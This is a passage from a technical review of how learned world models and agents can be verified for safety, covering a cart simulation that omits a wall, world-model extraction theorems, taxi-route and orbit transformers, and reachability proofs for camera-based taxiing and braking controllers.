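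Weaker knowledge may be enough for a safety proof. Suppose the engineer knows that the track has at most one wall and that any wall stops the cart completely. If a recorded run passed position 6.5 without stopping, any wall in a compatible model is beyond 6.5. Without knowing where the wall is, she can then prove that a controller never causes a collision if it keeps the cart to the left of 6.5. If she has to allow for obstacles that sometimes fail to stop the cart, the recorded run no longer supports this proof.

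### How small a region an error can occupy

The blind model passes because its error is confined to the wall. A model whose predictions change gradually can't have an error like this, and Aguilar Martín calculates how far such an error must spread. Suppose that two models both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and that their predictions differ by η for some state and action. At a distance d from that point, each prediction has changed by at most L·d, so the two still differ by at least η − 2L·d. They therefore disagree by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

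(η − ε)/(2L).

Distance here means the largest difference in position, velocity or thrust. Without the wall, the cart's equations have L = 1.27. In the paper's test cases near the wall, ignoring the wall causes an error of about 4.2. If two models with L = 1.27 differed by that much at one point, they would disagree by more than 0.01 everywhere within 1.65 of that point. To confine the disagreement to within 0.1 of the point, at least one of them would need an L of about 21. Aguilar Martín calls this a localisation budget, since a smaller region requires a larger L. In the three dimensions used here, reducing the region's volume by a factor of a thousand requires ten times the L.

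The rule "if the position reaches 8, set the velocity to zero" has no finite L, because two nearly identical states can have very different successors. A program can therefore omit or include the rule without changing any other prediction. Linear regression can't add the rule separately in this way. When Aguilar Martín added four wall contacts to its 3,200 data points, its largest error away from the wall rose from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.01, and it still predicted that the cart would pass through the wall. The exemption applies only to sudden jumps. A force that stops increasing at some speed produces a kink, which still has a finite L.

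For gradual models, an engineer can use the budget to exclude large errors between the tested points. If every point in a region lies within ρ of a tested point, the model's prediction and the true outcome each change by at most L·ρ between the two. So if the model's error was at most ε at every tested point, its error anywhere in the region is at most ε + 2L·ρ. Aguilar Martín shows that, with at least 95% probability, 40 random runs cover a region around the cart's starting point with ρ = 0.363. A model that passes the test with ε = 0.01 therefore has an error of at most 4.2 in that region, provided that neither it nor the real system has an L above 5.77. This limit is 4.5 times the L of the cart's own equations, so the result covers many smooth models. But the engineer has to know a limit on L for the real system, which passing the test doesn't provide.

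The region also extends only about half a unit from the starting position, while the planner with the blind model heads for position 12. Each simulated step in this planner's search is a query to the model, and only 1.9% of its queries had both a position and a speed within one unit of zero. That range contains the whole region, so the test's guarantee covers at most about 2% of the planner's queries.

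How much a model error hurts performance depends on these queries. If the planner never queries the model where it is wrong, it chooses the same actions as it would with the true model. Aguilar Martín also tried a planner that concentrates its search around the best sequences found so far. It rarely or never simulated passing through the wall, and using the blind model did not reduce its performance. But such a narrow search may also miss real rewards that are far away, so it is not a reliable protection against model errors.

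### What language models recovered from the data

In the main experiments, the language model received the cart's equations without the wall, along with 40 random runs. The same runs served as the acceptance test, with a tolerance of a billionth. With the wall at position 8, 10 of the first 20 samples contained no contact with the wall. For those ten samples, both GPT-5.4 and the smaller version wrote programs that omitted the wall, passed the test and led the planner into the wall. GPT-5.4 then received 20 new samples, and the result was the same for the ten that contained no contact.

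When the sample did contain a contact, the language models usually inferred the rule. Across the cart and the pendulum, they wrote exactly the right program in 105 of 111 attempts. Two of the six failures were rules that fitted only the recorded contacts and their surroundings, and the test rejected them. The other four included the correct pendulum stop but added a second one that does not exist, and the test accepted them. The 111 attempts are not independent, because many used the same random runs. They fall into 56 groups by simulation and sample, and every attempt was exactly right in 50 of those groups (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96%).

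The result was very different in the third simulation, where a point moves in a plane with two sticky patches and stays where it is if a step would take it into one. The language models did not recover the shape of a patch in any of 156 attempts, which came from 20 distinct samples. The attempts included circular patches, square patches, and prompts with extra guidance and three times as many corrections. With circular patches, the most common program had a straight boundary and treated everything beyond it as sticky. The test rejected every program in the 76 attempts of the main experiment with circles.

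Two further experiments narrow down the cause. GPT-5.4 found the exact radius for all 20 samples when the prompt stated that the patches were circles and gave their centres, but for none when the prompt gave only the circular form. Yet an ordinary least-squares fit recovered the near patch's centre and radius to within 0.1 on 12 of the 20 samples. After Aguilar Martín spread the contacts more widely around the patch, the fit worked on all 20, but GPT-5.4 still failed on all 20. An engineer who knows the form of a boundary should therefore fit it numerically. If she doesn't know that it is a circle, other shapes can fit the records equally well, such as the smallest convex region that contains all the points where the patch would have stopped the cart's counterpart.

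An earlier paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), found a similar problem in board games. Aguilar Martín omitted a rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The resulting program was correct on at least 98% of the states its planner visited, but the planner won only 40% of its games against an opponent that used the true rules. Here, examples of the rule in action did not lead the language models to infer it.

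Both papers have a single author, who designed these small, mostly noise-free simulations to exhibit the effect. The simulations don't measure how often a program for a real machine would omit an important rule. The success rates are for particular language models, and newer ones may do better. But the miss probability and the argument about identical scores apply to any learner.

### Tests that reach the rare event

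A separate test sample helps. Aguilar Martín found that 40 of 650 programs with a perfect score on the runs used to write them failed on 40 new runs. But the rare event must still occur in one of the two samples. With r = 0.0024, a second set of 40 runs lowers the chance of missing the wall in every run only from 91% to 83%.

Choosing different actions can help far more than adding runs. For a small game with hidden information, Aguilar Martín constructed a program that passed a test of 2,000 random games, but its planner lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the error. For the combination lock, too, one well-chosen sequence was as useful as a million random ones. Selecting from data already recorded helps less. *Mind-Studio* (2026) gives a language model the recorded transitions that reveal unusual rules instead of many examples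 of ordinary movement, but this can't supply an event that nobody recorded.

A physical machine that finds the wall by running the planner has to hit it. Aguilar Martín tested a planner that compares each prediction with what happens and, after an error, disregards any simulated path beyond that position. For the cart and the pendulum, this planner marked off the obstacle after one contact. That reduced the loss at every setting, though a substantial loss remained at some. With the patch at its furthest position, the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. This method cannot meet a specification that forbids even one collision, because it responds only after the first.

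### Failure-free testing

Engineers have long used the same formula to calculate an upper limit on a failure rate from a series of successful tests. If a system fails each test with probability r, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − r)^N. When this probability is below 5%, they can reject r, and every higher failure rate, with 95% confidence. After N tests without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 3/N. The exact calculation gives the 14% limit for the cooking robot's 20 successes.

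In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied such statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate), according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. With one death along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. For other comparisons, Kalra and Paddock calculated hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

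Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first of these distances. Its robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Many of these miles were driven carrying passengers, so they don't contradict the conclusion about testing before release. By the company's own comparison with human drivers, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

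These comparisons are possible sooner because injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths. For rarer outcomes, even millions of miles may provide little evidence. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven in Atlanta. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

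The statistics also apply only to conditions like those the cars drove in. Analysts point out that the cars are restricted to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A new city or a new version of the software can change the failure rate. Still, Waymo's miles are better evidence than the cart's test runs, because they come from the same system that carries the passengers. For the cart, 1,250 random runs without contact would show with 95% confidence that random actions hit the wall in fewer than 0.24% of runs, yet the planner with the blind model hits it every time.

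## Extracting a world model from a trained system

Unlike the planner that drove the cart into the wall, many trained agents don't use a program that anyone can read. A neural network maps the current situation and a goal directly to an action, and whatever it has learned about its environment is spread over millions of weights. If an engineer could recover this knowledge from the agent's choices, she would have a world model to verify, perhaps a better one than she could build herself.

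*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can extract a world model from an agent that is competent at enough goals. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The unknowns are the transition probabilities, such as the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

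### Questions in the form of paired goals

Suppose a robot drops a crate in 30% of its lifts, and an engineer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then lift the crate 50 times with at most k drops, or press a red button and then lift it 50 times with more than k drops. The robot can't influence the outcome of a lift, so it does best to press the button for the more likely result. The engineer only observes which button it presses, so the robot never has to lift anything.

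For k = 14, the chance of at most 14 drops is 45%, so a perfect robot presses red. For k = 15, the chance of at most 15 is 57%, so it presses green. The switch marks the median number of drops, and the engineer estimates p as 15/50 = 0.30. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may also choose the less likely result, but only if its probability is at least 0.9 times the other's. The two probabilities are not that close at k = 14 or k = 15, so this robot switches at the same point. The engineer finds the switch in about six questions by halving the range of k each time. She gets the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, without access to the network's weights.

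Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the difference between the extracted probability p̂ and the true one:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty lifts correspond to a depth of 101, because each lift has two sub-goals (taking hold of the crate and the outcome) and the button adds one more. At this depth, the error bound for the crate is 0.068, although the actual error in the example is zero. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, because the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth n grows for any fixed failure rate δ below 1. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the paired goals.

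The choices of a myopic agent, which pursues only immediate results, put no limit on any single transition probability. Such an agent's every goal is to be in one of certain states right after the next action. To choose optimally, it has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If all actions worked equally well, every choice would be optimal, whether the chance of success was 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove the result.

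### A hazard that occurs once in a hundred lifts

Suppose now that the robot drops the crate in only 1% of its lifts, and that it has a failure rate of 0.1 for goals up to depth 100. The error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the drop probability, so it doesn't guarantee that the extracted model contains the hazard. In this case the model omits it, because a depth of 100 allows only about 50 lifts. The chance of no drop in 50 lifts is 61%, so even a perfect robot chooses "no drops" over "at least one". It would make the same choice if drops were impossible, so the estimated drop probability is zero. With a failure rate of 0.1, the engineer needs goals with at least 75 lifts before the robot's choice is certain to reveal the hazard.

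Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth don't need to learn low-probability transitions. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for this hazard, the theorem requires a depth of about 22,000. For a fixed relative error, the required depth grows like 1/p, as did the number of random runs needed to reach the cart's wall.

The engineer can still use an estimate of zero if she treats it as a range. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 chooses "no drops" in 50 lifts only if the chance of no drops is at least 47%, so p, the chance of a drop on each lift, is at most 1.5%. A proof that holds for every p from 0 to 1.5% would cover the real robot.

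However, the failure rate is hard to confirm because it compares the robot with the best possible agent, and the engineer can calculate that agent's chance of success only if she knows the transition probabilities she is trying to learn. A robot that wrongly expected to drop the crate in 20% of lifts would answer just as consistently, and the procedure would return 0.2. Richens and colleagues show that if the engineer assumes only that the robot acts competently by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. The recovered model is useful for predicting the robot's behavior, but it doesn't support a proof about the crate.

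A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.066 at goal depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. For those trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. Using deeper goals thus helps only until the procedure has extracted what the agent has learned.

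All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked well on average, though perhaps not for every rare transition. But the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model. It doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model contain an implicit one.

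### Certifying one transition at a time

A real agent is good at some goals and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and the agent is not optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given bound below 1 at some goal depth. For example, if its chance of completing some task is 99% of the best possible, its failure rate is already above 0.1 on a goal that requires the task eleven times in a row. They therefore assess the agent separately for each transition.

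Their paired goals ask for exactly r drops or exactly r + 1 drops in n lifts. A perfect agent prefers r drops if p is below (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the point at which it switches places p between two neighbouring marks on a scale. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ·p(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.0074, half the figure from Richens and colleagues. But the two papers count differently. In the proof by Lu and colleagues, n is the number of lifts, so n = 100 means a depth of 201. At equal depth, the advantage is smaller:

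| Error bound for p = 0.01, δ = 0.1 | Depth 100 | Depth 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.0149 | 0.0105 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.0136 | 0.0074 |

A tighter bound doesn't always mean a better estimate. With 100 lifts, the older procedure returns exactly 0.01 for this hazard, while the newer one returns either 0.005 or 0.015. The second term of the newer bound also doesn't shrink with depth. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.031 however many lifts the goals include.

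The certification algorithm, Algorithm 1 in the paper, takes the true transition probability p as an input. Each of the agent's choices narrows the range of values for p that fit a failure rate of δ, and the algorithm certifies the transition only if the true p lies within the final range. Comparing the range with the true p shows that the robot is wrong to expect to drop 20% of the crates, which an engineer could not tell from its choices alone. But an engineer who already knows the true probability can put it straight into her world model. She learns from the certificate only that the agent's choices agree with that probability.

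Lu and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that a simulator, logged data or a targeted measurement can often supply the probability. They describe the method as an audit in a trusted test environment rather than a way to reconstruct unknown dynamics, and they leave a version without this input to future work. Such an audit can help an engineer decide which tasks to give an agent, but it can't reveal a hazard she doesn't know about. If her simulator gives a probability of zero because its developers left out the hazard, the algorithm certifies an agent that also ignores it and may reject an agent that accounts for it. The algorithm also uses only the agent's first action, so it can certify an agent that chooses the right button and then fails to carry out the task.

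Outside the certified transitions, a wrong model can explain the agent's behaviour. Suppose that a robot takes a long and unreliable route although a short corridor is safe. In reality it plans badly. In a model where the corridor floor is slippery, the same route is close to the best choice, so an observer who assumes that the robot is competent may infer a slippery floor. Lu and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the agent's failure rate on a set of goals exceeds γ, there is a model in which its failure rate on them is at most some smaller δ. That model must be wrong about at least one transition by more than

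(γ − δ)·M/((2 − δ)·n),

where M is the best possible chance of success. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, M = 0.9 and n = 100, this is only about 0.002, but it is a minimum. In an extreme case, the model assumes that all actions have the same effect. No choice is then worse than any other, and any behaviour counts as optimal for goals about which states to reach.

In their main experiments, with ten agents and 20 states, few transitions passed the strictest tests. At δ = 0.1, 46% passed with n = 25 and 29% with n = 100. At δ = 0.01, the figures were 26% and 7%. The researchers measured errors only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so these results don't cover rare hazards. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay in a well-certified area. When it had to fetch a pen and take it to a sheet of paper through a mostly uncertified area, it ran into walls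 and went round in circles.

In a test based on Atari games, the mean error at δ = 0.01 and n = 100 was 0.053, but the theorem allows an error of at most 0.008 for a certified transition. If this mean covers only certified transitions, as the means in the main tests do, it contradicts the theorem. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even a perfect extraction describes only the environment in which the agent has shown its competence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict when that environment changes. They assume that the agent knows exactly what each decision leads to in the original environment, and that it always chooses what it believes is best. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the agent's beliefs about anything else.

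In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Of every five patients, two have normal blood pressure. One of these two recovers with A, and both recover with B. Among all five, two recover with A and three with B, so the system prefers B. Now suppose all patients also take a drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Nobody has seen how the other three would respond to either treatment with normal blood pressure, so anywhere from one to four of the five may recover with A, and from two to five with B. The system's world model may therefore put B's recovery rate up to 80 percentage points above A's, or up to 40 below. Either possibility fits everything the system has done so far, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

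Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for such interventions. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if, under the new conditions, another decision's worst case is better than the first one's best case. This usually requires the new conditions to have been common before. Suppose that nine in ten patients already had normal blood pressure, and that B helped eight of those nine and A helped only one. With the drug, A can help at most two in ten patients and B must help at least eight, so the observer knows that the system won't choose A. An engineer doesn't always need to predict the exact choice, because ruling out the dangerous ones is enough for safety.

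If the agent learns that something has changed, but the change could be anything, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data. The observer can rule out more with records from several environments and less with weaker assumptions about the agent. In the original example, the worst case for B grows from a disadvantage of 40 points to 55 if the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment may be off by 0.1 in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions. If the agent pursues a goal of its own and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the patients' recovery, the agent's past behaviour is no guide.

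Some safety specifications refer to what would have happened if the system had acted differently. By one common definition, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better with the alternative. If treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%, these rates don't show whether the patients helped by A would also be helped by B. The system may therefore believe that choosing B harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients. For a similar definition of fairness, Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent's behaviour, however extensively, can't show whether it believes its decisions are fair.

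These results are consistent with the extraction theorem. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals in a familiar environment than to adapt to a changed one. Transition probabilities can show how often normal blood pressure and recovery occur together after each treatment, but they generally don't determine whether one causes the other, and the effect of the new drug depends on that.

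### Taxi routes and an impossible map

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. To do this well, it may have to represent the world the sequences come from. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where they knew the true map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

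They took the start and destination of real rides and generated three sets of routes between them: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to each street's length to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. They then trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next direction, such as "north", from the start, the destination and the directions so far.

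By the usual tests, the models had learned the map. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear function of each model's internal values identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs.

A model can pass the next-turn test with almost no knowledge of the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

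Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations, following the Myhill–Nerode idea that a state is a class of histories with the same possible futures. The compression score measures how well the model treats two routes alike when they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Some continuations are valid from one state but not from another, and distinction recall is the share of these that the model gets right. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether the model still produced a valid route.

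| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid. Replacing 1% of turns with detours lowered the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. A safety claim based on that model's performance without detours would therefore not hold when roads are closed.

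Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even for the model trained on random walks, this map had streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers over other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

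The random walks gave the best model because, like the varied inputs to the heater, they covered situations that narrower data leaves out. Shortest routes, for example, never show what happens after a wrong turn. But the random walks also supplied about forty times as much text as the shortest routes, so the quantity of data may explain part of the difference. Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. One trained on synthetic games scored well on compression and distinction and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly on all three.

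Large language models had the same weakness in a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, so it often allowed different continuations after two sets of clues with the same meaning. Eight models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

The taxi models find routes very well without a coherent map. This is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which requires competence at many kinds of goal. In a city where every turn has a certain outcome, each transition probability is 0 or 1, and the error bound is zero for any failure rate below 1. An agent with such a failure rate on all the paired goals would reveal the exact map. The models trained on shortest routes are competent at one kind of task under undisturbed conditions, and the detours show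 that this competence is narrow.

### Orbits without gravity

A later study by Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), examines planetary orbits instead of streets. Kepler described these orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict an undisturbed orbit, but only Newton's also predicts what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine or another planet passes close by. Supporting a safety claim about a manoeuvre therefore requires knowing the force.

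"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer trained on orbits and tested with an inductive bias probe. The probe gives the trained model a small amount of data from a new task and tests how it extrapolates. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should depend on the forces between the bodies. The model predicted positions very accurately, but its extrapolations did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

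Similar probes suggest that Othello models and models that track a position on a lattice instead tend to treat two states as alike if the same next moves are legal in both, even when the states differ in other ways. Models with better probe results also did better after further training on tasks that depend on the true state, so the probe measures something of practical value.

More data may not fix the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not emerge in a transformer the size of GPT-2 even after training on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data. It examines the model's inductive biases as the possible cause. These are the built-in preferences that determine which of several adequate explanations a model adopts.

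## Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking: proofs on a learned simulator

Researchers have produced safety proofs for vehicles that steer or brake by camera, using a model learned from recorded data in place of the camera. No safety proof depended on the models of Manhattan or of planetary orbits.

One such vehicle is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates from each picture the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and the angle θ between its heading and the centreline. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Simple geometry gives the aircraft's motion for any steering angle. But no formula gives all the pictures that the camera could return from one position, since the light, the skid marks and the visible part of the painted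 line vary.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images of 8 by 16 pixels from a flight simulator. Its generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's state and two latent variables, numbers that vary freely to cover the differences between images from the same position.

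Together, the generator and the controller form one network that turns a state and two latent values into a steering angle. The verifier divides the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values, calculates the region the aircraft could reach one step later, and marks every cell that region touches. Repeating this gives the reachable set. If the aircraft can start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline. If the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, the verifier could not rule out that it leaves the runway.

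### A distant car that the verifier could not clear

Marking whole cells adds states the vehicle can't reach, and these accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced them by analysing several steps as one large network, so the verifier rounds to whole cells less often. This and a more exact treatment of each step shrank the final region for the aircraft from 661 cells to 240.

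The second case is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. The controller acts twenty times a second. Suppose the car is 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 metres per second. In each step it travels at most 1.5 centimetres, but rounding lets it enter the next cell, 60 centimetres closer. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

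The verifier couldn't prove any cell safe when it analyzed one step at a time, but it proved 2,669 safe when it analyzed three steps together. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 of the other cells, and 3,868 remained undecided. When the controller acted just five times a second, the car braked slightly worse, but only 3.5% of cells remained undecided because the verifier had fewer steps to round.

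### Two learned cameras

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to real conditions. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes them by using a network that turns each state into exactly one image. Training penalises differences between the generated and true images, and between the controller's commands in response to each. The verifier describes a set of states as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. It passes this set exactly through linear layers and encloses the result of each nonlinear layer in a slightly larger set.

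Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latent variables but gave them a physical meaning. Their colour model of the braking scene has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The driving simulator CARLA supplied the true altitude with every training image. The state determines the layout of the image, and the altitude rescales and shifts the colour channels and the features just before them. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about half a minute. During verification, the altitude may take any value at each step of a twentieth of a second. This makes the reachable set larger than necessary but can't make a proof wrong.

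For each cell, the procedure first simulates thousands of runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates the reachable set forward and splits the cell where the result is too loose. It then tries several steps at once. Finally, it calculates backward from the collision and checks whether the forward set contains any state that could still lead there. The backward calculation accounted for most of the cells proved safe.

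| | Deterministic model | Stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | State | State and sun altitude |
| Systems verified | Cart with a pole, car on a hill, pendulum | Emergency braking in colour |
| Result on the model | Proved 85%, 96% and 93% of the cells that reach the goal | Proved 47% of cells safe, found collisions in 35%, left 18% open |
| Computing cost | 1.5 to 3.5 hours per system on 64 processor cores | 550 GPU-hours |
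| Comparison with the simulator's camera | Bound on the gap between trajectories | Similarity of pictures |

The compute requirements aren't directly comparable because the systems differ. Akinwande and colleagues had so far analysed almost none of the open cells, and they estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They used the taxiing aircraft only to compare images, since Cai's group had already verified it.

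The same procedure settled every cell of the grayscale braking problem in 1,043 GPU-hours, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. But this result concerns Cai's GAN, which reproduces the scene poorly. Its structural similarity score is 0.45, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for a small grayscale world model. Accuracy and provability also conflict in the controller. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified only 10 cells with the most accurate of three distance-estimation networks, which had an average error of 0.17 metres, and 120 with a simpler network whose error was 0.38 metres.

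Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller. In the vehicle model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. No controller could stop the car in time from just under a third of all starting states.

### How the model's error grows

To carry a proof over to the real vehicle, the engineer needs a limit on the gap between the model's state and the real one. This limit has the same form as in the lemma from *SAD-Flower*. If the model's one-step error is at most ε, its Lipschitz constant is L, and both start in the same state, the gap after T steps is at most

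ε·(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

The lemma compares runs with identical actions. Here, a difference in state changes the camera image and therefore the command, so L must describe the whole loop of camera model, controller and vehicle.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 (where the formula becomes ε·T), and 11.6 for L = 1.1. To reduce the bound to 0.1 with L = 1.1, the engineer would need an ε below 0.00009. Errors can stay small when a controller pulls the aircraft back to the centreline, but they multiply when a pole is falling.

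If the bound ε is valid only in some region, the engineer widens the model's reachable set at each step by the bound on the gap and checks that the widened set stays in the region. If it does, the real system stays there too, because the error at any step that could take it out is still within the bound.

For the braking car, ε depends on commands rather than pixels. Suppose the real picture always leads to a braking command 0.1 weaker than the generated one does, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2.5 seconds, the real car is 1.35 metres per second faster than the model's car and 1.65 metres closer to the obstacle. A difference of a few pixels between the two pictures can have a large effect of this kind, even though a difference of thousands may have none.

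### Physical limits and Gaussian processes

The strongest source for ε is a known limit that holds at every state, such as the greatest force that wind can exert on the vehicle. Such a bound stays valid when the controller changes, as long as the vehicle stays in the region the bound covers. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) combines such a limit with data. Like the cart's acceptance test, it extends an error bound from the training points to the points between them, but it does so with a limit on how fast the error itself can change. In a one-dimensional example, the error changes by at most 0.1919 per unit of distance, and the resulting ε is 0.1859 everywhere between −1 and 2. An engineer who only estimates that rate from samples may miss a sudden jump, such as the one at the cart's wall.

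The bound can also vary from place to place. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses such a bound to plan paths close to the training data, where the error is small.

Gaussian-process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which is small near the data and large elsewhere. Under suitable assumptions, there is a chosen probability that the estimate's error is at most a calculated multiple of that uncertainty at every point of a region simultaneously. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) compares two such assumptions. The first is that the function's RKHS norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the engineer's choice of kernel, is within a known limit. The second is that the function is a random draw from the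 Gaussian process.

If one of these assumptions is true, a new controller doesn't invalidate the bound. It may take the vehicle to places where the bound is too wide to be useful, but the engineer can see this in advance. Justifying the assumption is difficult. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, describes finding a limit on the norm as a largely unsolved problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms which rely on such a limit can't currently ensure safety in practice. A smooth kernel also excludes walls and other jumps. Engineers often find the rigorous bounds too wide and replace them with rules of thumb, which removes the guarantee. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) derives tighter bounds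 for this reason.

### Conformal prediction and the runs it covers

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness. The engineer records the error in each calibration run and sorts the errors. With 99 runs, the error in a new run will be no larger than the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95%. This requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the others. The guarantee is an average over runs, so there may be starting states from which the model is always wrong.

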